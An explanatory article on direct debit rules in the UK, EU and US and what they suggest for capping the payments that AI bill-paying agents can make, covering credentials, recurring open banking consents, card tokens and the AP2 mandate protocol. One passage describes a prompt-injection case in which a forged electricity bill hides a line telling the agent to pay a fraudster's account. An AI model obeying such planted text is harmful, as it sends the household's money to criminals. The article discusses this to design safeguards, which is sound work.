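# Direct debit mandates as a model for limiting what AI agents can spend on bills

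## How direct debits work and what a bill-paying AI agent is given

A direct debit is a payment that a company, the biller, collects from a customer's bank account with permission the customer gave in advance. This permission is called a direct debit mandate (a Direct Debit Instruction on UK forms). UK households pay many of their regular bills this way, such as electricity and council tax. Once the mandate is in place, the money leaves the account each month, in whatever amount the biller asks for, without further action by the customer, until someone cancels the mandate.

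AI agents are a newer way to delegate paying bills. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The company that supplies it to the customer is the agent provider. An agent needs access to money to pay bills, and people often give it much wider access than the bills require. Direct debit has long let outsiders take money from an account without asking each time, so its rules are a natural place to look for limits on agents. How well those rules fit depends on what the customer hands over in each arrangement, and to whom.

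An example household has six monthly bills: council tax at £190, electricity at £130, gas at £100, car insurance at £85, water at £50 and broadband at £45. The amounts vary slightly from month to month, but the total stays at about £600 and no single bill goes above £200.

### One electricity bill by direct debit

The customer first gives the electricity supplier permission on paper, by phone or online, along with the account holder's name, bank, sort code and account number. The supplier collects the form, which gives authority to the customer's bank. Bacs, the part of the payments operator Pay.UK that handles direct debits, describes the mandate in its guide for billers as permission for one named organisation to collect varying amounts on variable dates that the customer has agreed.

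The supplier then passes the details to the bank. Under the electronic procedure, the supplier keeps the signed form and sends only the data, as Bacs explains in its answers to billers' questions. The customer does not have to log in to the bank and confirm. *Direct debits*, a technical manual from the British payments company TrueLayer, describes a set-up process without this step, in which the mandate takes two or three working days to become active.

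Much of the checking therefore applies to the biller. A company that wants to collect direct debits needs a bank to sponsor it, and Bacs' *Direct Debit* lists checks on the company's integrity, financial standing and administrative capability. The bank must also approve the wording the company shows customers. A smaller company can collect through an approved bureau instead of connecting to Bacs itself.

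The supplier must tell the customer how much it will take and when, before the first collection and again whenever the amount or date changes. This information is usually on the bill. For example, a household that receives a bill for £130 with a collection date on it has until that date to query the amount.

To collect, the supplier sends Bacs a file listing the account details and amount for each customer it wants to charge, the processing date, and its own account as the destination. Collection takes three days. On the first, Bacs receives the file and checks that the data is valid. On the second, the customers' banks receive and process their parts of the file. On the third, £130 leaves the household's account and enters the supplier's at the same moment. No money moves before then, and the supplier can recall a payment up to a cut-off time. This is a pull payment because the payee starts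 it, whereas a push payment is started by the payer or someone acting for the payer.

The customer's bank pays because it has the mandate on file. It knows whom the customer agreed to pay and can show the customer a list of all such payees, but it has no figure to check the £130 against. According to TrueLayer's manual, a direct debit mandate has no payment limit or expiry date, so the biller can take payments of any value until the customer revokes the mandate. If a clerk at the supplier typed £1,300 instead of £130 and the account held enough, the bank would pay the £1,300.

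The customer sees the debit on their statement the same day, sometimes under a name other than the company's. Direct Debit, the scheme's website for consumers, tells people not to "set up and forget" and to check for wrong amounts or dates and for unfamiliar payees.

The supplier decides the amount and date of each payment, but cannot use the mandate to send the customer's money to anyone else. The customer does not approve individual payments or set a maximum amount in the mandate, but can cancel it at any time by telling either the bank or the supplier. According to Direct Debit, the bank must refund money taken in error, even if the supplier made the error, but does not settle disputes over the customer's contract with the supplier. Pay.UK makes suppliers follow the scheme's rules, and the Financial Ombudsman Service hears disputes between consumers and financial firms.

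### The same bill through an agent

Suppose the household gives the job to an agent instead. The supplier emails its bill for £130. The agent finds the amount, due date and payment details in the email, checks them against whatever the household has told it, and decides whether to pay. If it decides to pay, it either sends a bank transfer, which is a push payment, or enters card details on the supplier's website. A card payment falls between the two types because the supplier's side submits the charge, but only after the agent chooses to hand over the card details.

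Services of this kind are already on sale. The Indian payment company Setu's product page, *Agentic Bill Payment*, describes an agent that gathers a customer's bills into one chat and pays them on request. The software gives the agent a small set of functions for finding the biller, retrieving the amount, starting the payment and checking its status. If an electricity bill jumps from 1,500 rupees to 4,000, the agent alerts the customer and waits for explicit confirmation. Payments come out of money the customer has blocked off beforehand.

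Ordinary direct debit has no equivalent of that alert. A biller gives notice of the higher amount and collects it unless the customer objects, whereas an agent acting for the customer can compare the bill with last month's and withhold payment. This is an advantage, though only the vendor has described how it works.

The agent can also misread a bill. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a US law firm's guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that misreads an invoice and overpays a supplier. Setu's design reduces this risk because a dedicated function gives the agent the amount, whereas an agent working from an inbox has to find it in a document.

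A bill-paying agent is also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides or places instructions in material the agent reads to make the agent follow them. A fraudster might email the household a convincing electricity bill containing a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the agent to treat a new bank account as the supplier's. A forged bill does not redirect a direct debit, because the bill only informs the customer and the payment is made from the file the supplier sent to Bacs. The agent, however, takes the payment details from the bill, so whoever writes the bill has some influence over where the money goes.

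An agent also makes it harder to tell whether a payment was authorised. In payment law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund one that wasn't. A mandate or a click on a "pay" button makes consent easy to identify. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, a note from a British law firm, describes an agent's payment as coming from a system that interprets standing objectives, with nobody reviewing the individual transaction. The household agreed that the agent should pay the electricity bill, but it is much less clear whether that agreement covers £130 sent to a fraudster's account. The Wilson Sonsini guide treats the user's authorisation as the threshold question for anyone building such a product.

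### What the agent may hold

A payment credential is anything that lets its holder pay from an account, such as a login, a card number, a token or a signing key. An agent may be instructed to pay only six bills, but that limit holds only if the agent follows its instructions. If the agent makes a mistake or a fraudster is steering it, the credential determines which payments it can make. The table compares what five credentials would allow in those cases, with a direct debit mandate for reference, assuming that no bank, card issuer or fraud filter steps in.

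| Credential | Who can receive the money | The most the holder can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Bank login | Anyone the customer could pay online | Whatever the customer could move from the accounts behind the login |
| Stored card | Any business that accepts the card | The credit limit, or the account balance for a debit card |
| Limited card token | One merchant, or any merchant if the token has no merchant restriction | The amount set for that token |
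| Open banking consent for recurring payments | The business named in the consent | The limits in the consent |
| Funded wallet | Anyone who can accept payment from that kind of wallet | The balance in the wallet |
| Direct debit mandate | The named biller | No limit except the money available |

The bank login is the broadest of these and needs no special product, since the customer only has to type a username and password into the agent's interface. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that large US banks were finding third-party agents inside customer accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login details. The banks call these agents unauthorised because most of them require people to log in themselves. This differs from an unauthorised payment, which the customer has not agreed to. One bank executive said the bank struggles to tell whether a user has authorised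 an agent or the agent has got into the account on its own. Mills's account rests largely on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But the difficulty follows from the use of a password, which works the same way whoever types it.

Several banks have responded by blocking agents. Most are also allowing, or moving towards, read-only access, which lets software see an account without acting on it. ChatGPT's personal finance feature, for example, can see balances and transactions but cannot see full account numbers or change anything, according to The Next Web. An agent with read-only access could warn the household that the account is £40 short for Thursday's electricity bill, but it could not pay the bill.

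A stored card gives an agent less access than a login, because it reaches only one account and works only at businesses that take cards. These limits don't restrict a bill-paying agent much. An agent that can use the card to pay £130 to the electricity supplier can also use it to spend £130, or £1,300, at an online shop.

Limited card tokens address this. A token substitutes for the real card details and can allow far less than the card itself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced such a system in November, at first for some US subscribers. Constantin (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so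 neither the agent nor the business sees the real ones. OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period.

The payments company Stripe offers something similar through Link, its consumer wallet. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, explains that the agent files a spend request and receives a one-time card or a token once the customer approves. Spending can be restricted by amount, currency and merchant. Link also applies a daily spending limit that the customer cannot raise, and disconnecting the agent makes any unused cards expire. Link tells users that they are approving only the proposed amount and remain responsible for the agent's purchases, even if it accidentally buys a different product. For the household, a one-time card for £130 that works only at the electricity supplier would leave little room for error. Without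 the merchant restriction, the agent could spend the £130 at any business that takes cards.

Open banking is a regulated arrangement that lets customers authorize a licensed third party to read their account or start payments from it without sharing their login. The version suited to bills is the variable recurring payment, a series of bank payments that the third party starts within limits the payer agreed to once. Like a direct debit mandate, this agreement names the business that receives the money, but it also sets a payment limit and a period of validity, which the mandate does not.

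The simplest way to limit losses is a funded wallet, which holds only what the customer put in. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on PayBox, a consumer wallet for agents from the cryptocurrency payments firm MoonPay. PayBox uses an open protocol, and transactions do not need MoonPay's permission. The wallet therefore works with any merchant, but MoonPay does not block bad payments. Fortune found it unclear how PayBox would handle mistakes. A household that loaded £600 could lose all of it, which is far better than losing its savings but would leave six bills unpaid.

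### Authority for the biller and authority for the agent

Under a direct debit mandate, a household authorises one known company to collect whatever it says the household owes. Leaving the amount open is tolerable because the company has passed its bank's checks, has an account the bank can trace, and wants to stay in the scheme. If an electricity supplier takes £1,300 by mistake, the household and the banks know which company has the money.

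An agent's credential lets software acting for the payer choose whom to pay, how much and when. Unlike a company that collects by direct debit, the agent is not owed money and is not a vetted member of a payment scheme. Six direct debits are six separate permissions, so a problem at the water company cannot affect the broadband payment, whereas a single bank login covers all six bills and every other possible payee.

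The bank also has less information when an agent pays a bill. It can match each direct debit collection to a mandate that names the biller, but if it sees only a login and a transfer, it has nothing to check them against. The law firm Freshfields (2026) observes that payment firms have to work out how to verify that an agent is legitimate and whether they can ensure that its payments match the payer's instructions.

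An agent mandate, which is a permission, limited in advance, for an AI agent to make payments for the payer, would supply the missing record. For this household, it might set a per-payment cap of £200 and a period cap of £600 on total payments each month. A frequency limit would allow each payee one payment a month, and a payee list would restrict payments to the six billers. Only the payee list has a close counterpart in the direct debit mandate, which fixes the payee but lets the biller set the amount.

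Bank payment systems do not yet offer all of this in one permission. Hilali (2026), a product strategist at the payments company TrueLayer, writes in *The three levels of agentic autonomy* that recurring open banking mandates link a customer to one specific merchant. The current UK framework does not support a mandate that is held by the agent or covers several merchants. The household would therefore need six separate consents, one for each biller, with no shared £600 cap.

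## What protects the payer under direct debit rules

UK direct debit rules protect the payer through checks on who may collect, warning before the amount changes, the right to cancel, and a refund that the bank pays first and later recovers from the biller. The mandate itself sets no maximum amount. EU and US rules use much the same protections with different deadlines, and EU law also lets payers ask for limits.

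### Limits that EU payers can ask for

Regulation 260/2012 is the EU law on bank transfers and direct debits in euro. Article 5(3)(d) gives payers the right to instruct their bank to limit collections to a certain amount, a certain frequency, or both. Payers can also have the bank block all direct debits, block those from particular billers, or allow only those from billers they name. The last option is in effect a list of approved payees that the bank enforces.

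If the example household lived in Dublin and paid the same bills in euro, it could tell its bank to accept direct debits only from its six billers, once a month and for no more than €200 at a time. The bank would refuse a mistaken €1,300 collection before any money moved. It would also refuse a correct €215 collection after a cold January, and the household would then have to pay the supplier another way or fall into arrears.

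Payers get these limits only if they ask for them. The bank must tell them about the right, but if they give no instruction, their direct debit is as open-ended as a British one. Banks do not have to offer the limits when neither side is a consumer, so a small company paying its software supplier has no legal right to a cap. The regulation does not cover sterling direct debits.

Under Article 5, if a mandate's scheme gives the payer no right to a refund, the payer can also require the bank to check the amount and frequency of each collection against the mandate before debiting the account. The law does not require this check if the payer has a right to a refund. For most consumer direct debits, the bank pays without checking the amount, and the payer relies on getting a refund.

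### Who may collect, and with how much warning

Besides passing the general vetting, a UK biller that sets up mandates electronically must satisfy its bank about how it will check customers' identities, according to Bacs' *FAQs*, because the customer's bank never sees a signature. Software can confirm that a sort code and account number form a valid pair, but this does not show that the account belongs to the person who typed them in. Somebody could sign up for broadband with a neighbour's account details. The neighbour's bank must then refund the neighbour at once, and the broadband company bears the loss. A biller may also have to repay what it collected under a mandate if it cannot produce a copy within seven working days of a bank's request.

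The euro scheme relies even more on the biller. *SEPA Direct Debits* (Schacht, 2012), an encyclopedia entry on the Single Euro Payments Area, explains that the customer's signature authorises the biller to collect and the bank to pay. Each mandate has its own reference and a number identifying the biller, so the parties can trace a collection to a particular permission. In the core scheme, which consumers use, neither bank normally checks that the mandate exists.

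Under a separate scheme for payments between businesses, the payer confirms the mandate with its own bank, and the bank checks for that confirmation before paying. In exchange, the payer has no right to a refund of a payment it authorised, even if the biller took too much. Schacht thought the core scheme might protect payers too much and the business scheme too little, since a company overcharged from abroad would have to pursue the biller itself.

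In the United States, direct debits travel through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, under rules written by an association called Nacha. Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments, requires that a consumer authorise recurring debits in writing, with a signature or an electronic equivalent, and receive a copy. The biller's bank guarantees to the other banks that this authorisation exists. If more than 0.5% of a biller's debits are returned as unauthorised, Nacha can open an inquiry and the biller's bank has to bring the rate down.

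Warning periods vary, and billers can often shorten them by agreement:

- In the UK, the default is ten working days plus time for the post. GoCardless' *The Direct Debit Guarantee*, a guide from a company that collects direct debits for other businesses, describes a shorter period in its own terms: three working days, by email.
- In the euro scheme, the biller must announce the amount and date 14 calendar days ahead unless the two sides agree otherwise.
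- Under Regulation E, the biller or the consumer's bank must send written notice at least ten days ahead if the amount differs from the previous debit or from the amount authorised.

Regulation E allows a consumer to agree to receive notice only when a debit falls outside a stated range, or when it differs from the last one by more than a stated amount. An American household whose electricity normally costs $100 to $160 could choose to hear only about bills outside that range. The range doesn't cap payments. A debit of $400 still goes through on its due date unless the household reads the notice and acts on it.

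### Stopping a collection

A UK customer can cancel a mandate through the bank without the biller's agreement, and can claim a refund if the biller collects again. In the EU, the payer can revoke a direct debit until the end of the business day before the agreed date. EU payers also have the right to block a named biller. This is useful because the biller keeps the mandate, so a biller that ignored a cancellation letter could keep sending collections to a bank that didn't know about the cancellation.

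US consumers have to act earlier. They can stop a recurring debit by telling their bank, by phone or in writing, at least three business days before it is due. If they phone, the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days. The biller may send notice of a changed amount as late as ten days before the debit. That leaves the consumer at most five to seven days to decide, depending on where the weekend falls, less any time the notice spends in the post. A UK customer on GoCardless's three-day notice may have even less time, but has a stronger right to a refund.

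A household that cancels the direct debit for its electricity ends only the supplier's permission to collect payments. It still owes the supplier for the electricity and has to arrange another way to pay.

### Following one refund back to the biller

If the supplier's clerk does type £1,300 instead of £130, the household can use the Direct Debit Guarantee. Any bank that accepts direct debit instructions must offer this guarantee, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's guidance for banks, and the refund must be full and immediate. Bacs' *Indemnity claims* describes the refund as a duty under the scheme's rules. The money then moves as follows, on GoCardless's account of the process:

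1. The household tells its bank that the amount was wrong. It does not have to approach the supplier first.
2. The bank satisfies itself that there was an error. Here the supplier's own bill for £130 is enough.
3. The bank credits the full £1,300 to the household's account.
4. The bank notifies the supplier through Bacs with an indemnity claim, an electronic demand for repayment that includes a code for the reason.
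5. The supplier can challenge the claim before it settles.
6. If the claim stands, the bank reclaims the £1,300 from the supplier automatically, 14 working days later.
7. The supplier asks the household for the £130 that it still owes, and can go to court for it if necessary.

The household gets its money back from the bank at the third step, and the bank recovers that money at the sixth, about 20 days later. At an interest rate of 5% a year, going without £1,300 for that long costs the bank about £3.56. If the bank couldn't recover the money, it would lose the whole £1,300 and have a good reason to question every claim.

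That recovery depends on the vetting. The supplier's bank has checked its finances, and the supplier has promised in advance to repay errors and expects to collect from thousands of other customers next month. A fraudster who persuades someone to send a bank transfer has made no such promise and will probably empty the receiving account within hours. A bank that promised equally quick refunds on those transfers would often have to cover them with its own money.

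The arrangement also gives billers a reason to be careful. A biller that makes an error bears the cost of the refund and has to collect the correct amount again, and one that repeatedly breaks the rules on giving notice can lose its place in the scheme.

Refunds under the Guarantee are rare. In a guide last updated in September 2025, GoCardless puts them at "considerably less than 0.2%" of all direct debits, though it says the rate varies a great deal between types of business. GoCardless sells direct debit services, so it has an interest in reporting a low number. The figure counts genuine errors and false claims together, so it doesn't measure how common abuse is.

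A customer could abuse the refund right by buying foreign currency by direct debit, spending it, and then telling the bank that the payment was a mistake. GoCardless considers the risk of claims particularly high for sellers of expensive goods such as cars, for currency and loans, and for gambling and payday lending. A false claim is a crime under the Fraud Act 2006, and the biller can sue for money it is owed. But the biller has to recover the money itself, because the customer already has the refund.

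### Contract disputes and old claims

The Guarantee covers errors in the payment, such as a wrong amount, a wrong date or a collection after cancellation, but not disputes over the contract. If the electricity supplier raises its price, gives proper notice and collects the new amount, the bank has no duty to refund the increase, even if the household's contract ruled it out. Direct Debit also allows the bank to ask for more information to establish that an error occurred.

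GoCardless tells businesses that customers can claim under the Guarantee with no time limit. But an old claim is much harder to win than a recent one, as two customers found when they took their banks to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The ombudsman's decision *DRN-4755727* (2024) concerns a sole trader, Mr A, who made direct debit payments of between about £648 and £768 from January 2018 until September 2020. More than three years after the last payment, he claimed around £18,692 from Barclays. The bank gave the biller 14 working days to produce evidence before it would pay. Mr A objected that the Guarantee promised an immediate refund.

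The ombudsman sided with Barclays. After so long, it was not obvious that there had been an error, and the bank could reasonably check for one before refunding him. A hasty refund might have harmed Mr A, because the biller could have pursued him for the money. Barclays proposed to refund about £14,243 if the biller did not defend the claim. This excluded about £4,449 for collections that had failed for lack of funds. The Guarantee did not cover any card payments Mr A had made to replace them. Barclays also offered him £250 for handling the claim slowly.

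In *DRN-5482884* (2025), Ms H asked Santander to refund several years of direct debits to utility companies. The bank asked for information showing that the companies had made a mistake, and declined the claim when she did not supply it. Ms H argued that the Guarantee did not require customers to prove an error. The ombudsman disagreed in her case, because customers usually notice wrong amounts and dates quickly and she had let the payments run for years, and because her complaint looked as though it might be a billing dispute with the companies.

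Neither decision weakens the Guarantee for a household that spots a £1,300 debit on the day it happens, but both show that a quick refund depends heavily on whether the bank can see the error. An uncapped mandate does little to help the bank see it, because the correct amount appears only in the dealings between customer and biller. If the mandate set a maximum of £200, the bank could tell from its own records that £1,300 was wrong, even years later.

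### Refunds in the EU

Consumers in the euro core scheme can ask for their money back within eight weeks of a debit without giving a reason. The payer's bank credits the account immediately and recovers the amount from the biller's bank, which takes it from the biller. A household that paid a correct €130 bill could claim it back this way, but would still owe the supplier €130.

After eight weeks, a euro payer can reclaim only a payment they never authorised, and currently has to report it within 13 months of the debit. During those eight weeks, a euro payer has an easier claim than a British one. But if a payer discovers in the third month that the biller took too much, the British payer is better off, because the Guarantee still covers the error. The euro payer has to take the matter up with the biller, having authorised the debit.

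The EU is close to replacing the law behind these rights with a new Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the final compromise followed in April 2026. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to none, but The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives the date as 5 November. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the regulation on 1 December, according to Observador's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (2026). A vote of the full Parliament is listed for 14 December.

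According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If it is published in early 2027, banks will have until late 2028 to prepare for most of the new rules.

The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the payer's unconditional right to a refund of a direct debit within eight weeks. A bank and its customer can agree to waive this right, but only for payments that the customer authorised directly with the bank and, where applicable, knew about at least four weeks ahead. The text also extends the deadline for reporting an unauthorised payment from 13 months to 18.

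The rules on spending limits change more. Article 51 requires banks to let customers set a maximum for each transaction or for a period, and the maximum can differ between means of payment. The bank must refuse any payment that would exceed the limit, and cannot change the limit on its own initiative. If a customer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours by default, which gives someone deceived by a scam caller some time to reconsider. Customers can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change takes effect only after the existing delay has passed.

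These limits cover ordinary bank transfers, so they would extend the idea of a payer's cap from pull payments to push payments. But they are poorly suited to bills, because a household that pays €900 in rent by transfer cannot set a €200 maximum on all its transfers, even if €200 is plenty for each of its other bills. Article 51 also has no equivalent of the older right to allow only named billers.

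The regulation makes transfers harder to undo than direct debits. A payer can revoke a direct debit until the end of the business day before it is due. When a licensed third party starts a payment for the payer, as in open banking, the payer cannot revoke it after giving permission to start it.

For unauthorised payments, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day, as under current law. It can take up to 15 business days if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Where negligence is suspected, this looks less generous than current law as the EU's Court of Justice reads it. The court's ruling, reported in November in *BdP diz que acórdão do TJUE sobre fraudes confirma o que já seguia* (Alves, 2026), requires banks to refund fraud immediately even where there are signs of negligence. The Bank of Portugal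 stressed that such a refund is provisional and that the customer's bank can reclaim it by proving fraud or gross negligence.

A new refund right for impersonation fraud has drawn more attention than any of these rules. It applies when a fraudster poses as the consumer's bank, using a channel that appears to belong to the bank, and persuades the consumer to make a payment. The Portugal Brief points out that it does not cover fraudsters who pose as anyone else. A household that transfers €130 to a criminal because of a forged electricity bill would get no refund under this rule, but it could have reclaimed a €130 direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason.

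### Refunds in the US

American consumers have 60 days from the date their bank sends a statement to report an unauthorised or incorrect debit that appears on it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it. A consumer who misses that 60-day deadline may be liable for later unauthorised debits that a timely report would have prevented.

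Under Nacha's rules, the consumer's bank can return an unauthorised debit within 60 calendar days of settlement, with a signed statement from the customer, and recover the money from the biller's bank. Separate return codes cover debits the customer never authorised, debits taken after the customer withdrew permission, and debits taken with valid permission but for the wrong amount or on the wrong date. The bank normally has only two banking days to return an unauthorised debit from a business account.

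In the American system, as in the British one, the payer deals with their own bank, and the bank recovers the money from the biller's side. American refunds can take longer because Regulation E lets the bank investigate for ten business days before it credits anything.

### A scheme with a maximum built in

Variable recurring payments, the open banking alternative to direct debit, rely more on limits and less on refunds than direct debit does. Under the UK's open banking standard, the customer's consent sets a cap on each payment and at least one cap on the total per period, such as a week, month or year. It can also include start and end dates. The customer's bank holds these limits and refuses any payment request from the third party that breaks them. The customer can withdraw consent through either the bank or the third party.

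The household might agree to a maximum of £200 per payment and £200 per calendar month for its electricity. The standard has no separate limit on the number of payments, so the supplier could take £130 once or £20 ten times, as long as the monthly total does not exceed £200.

Variable recurring payments give the payer weaker refund protection because the Direct Debit Guarantee covers only direct debits. A household with a complaint about a variable recurring payment has to rely on the general law on unauthorised and incorrectly executed payments, or ask the supplier for the money. If a supplier mistakenly asks for £1,300 instead of £130, the bank blocks the variable recurring payment because it exceeds the cap, whereas it would pay the direct debit and refund it afterwards. If the supplier asks for £180, which is under the cap, both payments go through, but only the direct debit comes with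 a guaranteed refund from the bank. The payer therefore still needs a refund for errors too small to exceed the cap.

The table compares the schemes under the rules in force in December 2026.

| Scheme | Cap | Frequency limit | Payee control | Notice | Cancellation | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK direct debit | None | None that the bank enforces | One named biller per mandate | Ten working days plus post by default | Through the bank or the biller | Immediate for errors, with no deadline, but the bank may ask for evidence on old claims |
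| Euro direct debit, core scheme | If the payer asks the bank | If the payer asks the bank | One biller per mandate; the payer can also block billers or allow only named ones | 14 calendar days by default | Until the end of the business day before the debit | Eight weeks without a reason; 13 months if unauthorised |
| Euro direct debit, business scheme | No legal right where neither side is a consumer | No legal right where neither side is a consumer | The payer confirms each mandate with its bank | 14 calendar days by default | Until the end of the business day before the debit | Only if unauthorised |
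| US consumer ACH debit | None; the consumer can choose a range for notices | None that the bank must enforce | The biller that the consumer authorised | Ten days if the amount varies | Three business days before the debit | Report within 60 days of the statement; provisional credit if the investigation runs past ten business days |
| UK variable recurring payment | Per payment and per period | No count of payments; the period cap limits the total | The payee named in the consent | Depends on the agreement with the biller | Through the bank or the third party | General payment law only; no Direct Debit Guarantee |

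## The case for giving agents advance permission with limits

An electricity supplier can collect £130 from a household's account by direct debit whether or not anyone is at home, and few people think this reckless. Supporters of advance limits argue that AI agents could pay bills in the same way. A direct debit mandate covers only one biller, and the bank checks that it exists before paying. The household can cancel it without the biller's agreement. Because the biller cannot extend the mandate to other payees or revive it once cancelled, nobody has to watch each payment.

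An agent mandate could be even stricter because it can also limit amounts. If it caps spending at £200 per payment and £600 per month and lists six payees, the household knows before it signs how much could leave the account and which companies could receive it. Even if the agent misread every bill, the money would go to companies the household already pays, and they could credit any overpayment against later bills.

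A mandate also requires less of the household's attention. The household could look at the amounts side by side and make one decision about all 72 bills it pays each year. The agent would also keep paying while everyone was abroad.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes software that checks an AI agent's actions against a signed permission, modelled on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, under which one person acts in the name of another. That law already has rules on how far the authority extends, whether its holder can pass it on, and how to revoke it. On this view, the signature records who decided that the AI agent may act unattended. Racioppi concedes that it is not settled doctrine that a machine-readable mandate counts as a legal act of delegation.

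Some evidence suggests that consumers want limits on agents. Hilali, whose employer sells recurring bank payments, cites research in which 76% of consumers said it was important to set strict boundaries, such as spending limits, before an agent acts. But 58% also said it was essential to be able to cancel a purchase within 24 hours.

How much of this protection a household can get depends on how the agent pays. The agent might only set up and check direct debits, or it might start payments under a variable recurring payment consent, or hold a limited card token or signed mandate.

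### An agent that only looks after direct debits

The household could keep its six direct debits and give the agent no means of paying. The agent would compare each advance notice with last month's bill and check the bank statement afterwards through read-only access. The default notice is ten working days, so if the agent spots a £1,300 electricity bill, the household has time to query it or cancel the mandate. If nobody reacts, the bank pays and the household has to claim a refund.

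This covers all six bills and any other bill collected by direct debit, but not a one-off invoice from a plumber outside the scheme.

Letting the agent set up new direct debits is riskier than letting it check existing ones. Set-up needs no bank login, so an agent with the account details could sign the household up with any biller whose online form it can complete. To avoid this, a household can fill in the forms itself and leave only the checking to the agent.

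### An agent that starts payments under a recurring consent

Under a variable recurring payment consent, the bank holds a separate limit for each bill. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*, part of the UK's open banking standard, sets out the steps for creating a consent. The household agrees the payee, caps and dates with a licensed payment provider, which registers the consent with the household's bank. The bank then asks the household to log in and shows it the terms. The household can accept or reject them only as a whole. Once it accepts, the provider can start payments. An agent would have to work through such a provider, unless the company offering the agent held a licence itself.

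The provider, like the bank, has duties. According to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, it must not submit a payment outside the consent. It must also let customers choose the limits or change any that it has filled in for them, and keep the limits "sufficiently narrow" for the service. How narrow the limits are still depends on the numbers chosen. The sample consent in *Creating a cVRP Consent*, a guide for developers from the payment company Modulr, sets limits of £250 per payment and £1,000 per period. A household that copied those figures for its electricity would allow up to seven payments of £130 per period.

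The rules for counting payments towards a cap can block correct bills. If the household's electricity consent has a cap of £200 per calendar month and starts on 15 January, it covers only 17 of the month's 31 days, so the bank reduces January's allowance to about £110 and refuses the £130 bill. Counting months from the start of the consent avoids this. Refunds can also cause a problem because they do not restore the allowance. If the supplier takes £130 by mistake, returns it and then asks for the correct £125, the bank counts £255 towards the £200 cap and refuses the second payment.

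The consent can contain up to six payment caps, each covering a set period from a day to a year. A provider can also agree a frequency limit with the customer, although the standard does not include one. Yapily's *Recurring Payments* (2026), a payment provider's customer terms, lists frequency or timing rules among the things customers set. If the bank does not hold such a rule, the customer relies on the provider to follow it.

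The UK Payments Initiative, a scheme for these payments, launched in June 2026 and does not yet cover every bill. The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch open banking payment scheme* (2026) lists its first uses as payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services providers. *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025), an update from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, includes local government in the first phase. The household's council tax, electricity, gas and water therefore seem to fit. Car insurance also seems to fit if the scheme counts insurers as financial services providers, as does broadband if it counts as a utility. The plumber's invoice does not fall into any of the categories listed for the first phase.

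Under the technical standard, a provider that has a suitable contract with the bank can replace the six separate consents with one that omits the payee, and even the limits, and supply those details with each payment. An agent could then pay all six bills under one permission. But the bank would no longer have a list of payees the customer had approved, so the household would lose much of the protection that made the consent attractive.

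### An agent with a card token or signed mandate

A limited card token can pay the plumber if the plumber takes cards. It can also pay the household's regular bills if the token allows repeated payments and the companies accept cards, not just bank transfers or direct debits. If the token is for exactly £130, the household needs a new one when the electricity bill rises to £138.

A signed agent mandate can combine a payee list, spending caps, dates and a frequency limit in one record that several companies can check. The agent can use it only with billers and payment companies whose systems accept it, so a household can't just write one and send it to the water company. Agreeing on a common format is therefore as important as setting the limits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt at one.

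### How AP2 would handle the electricity bill

Google created AP2 and announced it in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, is using it as a starting point for specifications on payments by agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group for these specifications.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for AP2 version 0.2 describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either type can be open, which sets limits for a future payment, or closed, which authorises one particular payment.

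AP2 is designed mainly for shopping, but a biller can take the merchant's place. With the household absent when the bill arrives, the steps are:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. For the electricity bill, they might name the supplier and set a maximum of £200, once a month.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows these terms to the household. The household confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with the household's key. The mandates also name the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them.
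3. When a bill is due, the supplier creates a checkout for £130 and signs it.
4. The agent fills in a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for £130, and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the supplier's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents, which ties the mandate to that bill.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the household's wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider. The wallet checks the signatures and tests the £130 payment against every limit. If it passes, the wallet issues a payment token, sometimes with the card network's help.
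6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that they match its own bill and respect the household's terms, then starts the payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this bill.
8. The processor and the supplier return signed receipts, which the household can use as evidence in a dispute.

If the household is present, it sees the £130 bill and signs the closed mandates itself. The supplier or the wallet can also ask the household to do this when it cannot tell whether a payment meets the limits. The checking software treats any limit it does not recognise as failed, so a company cannot skip a limit because its software is out of date.

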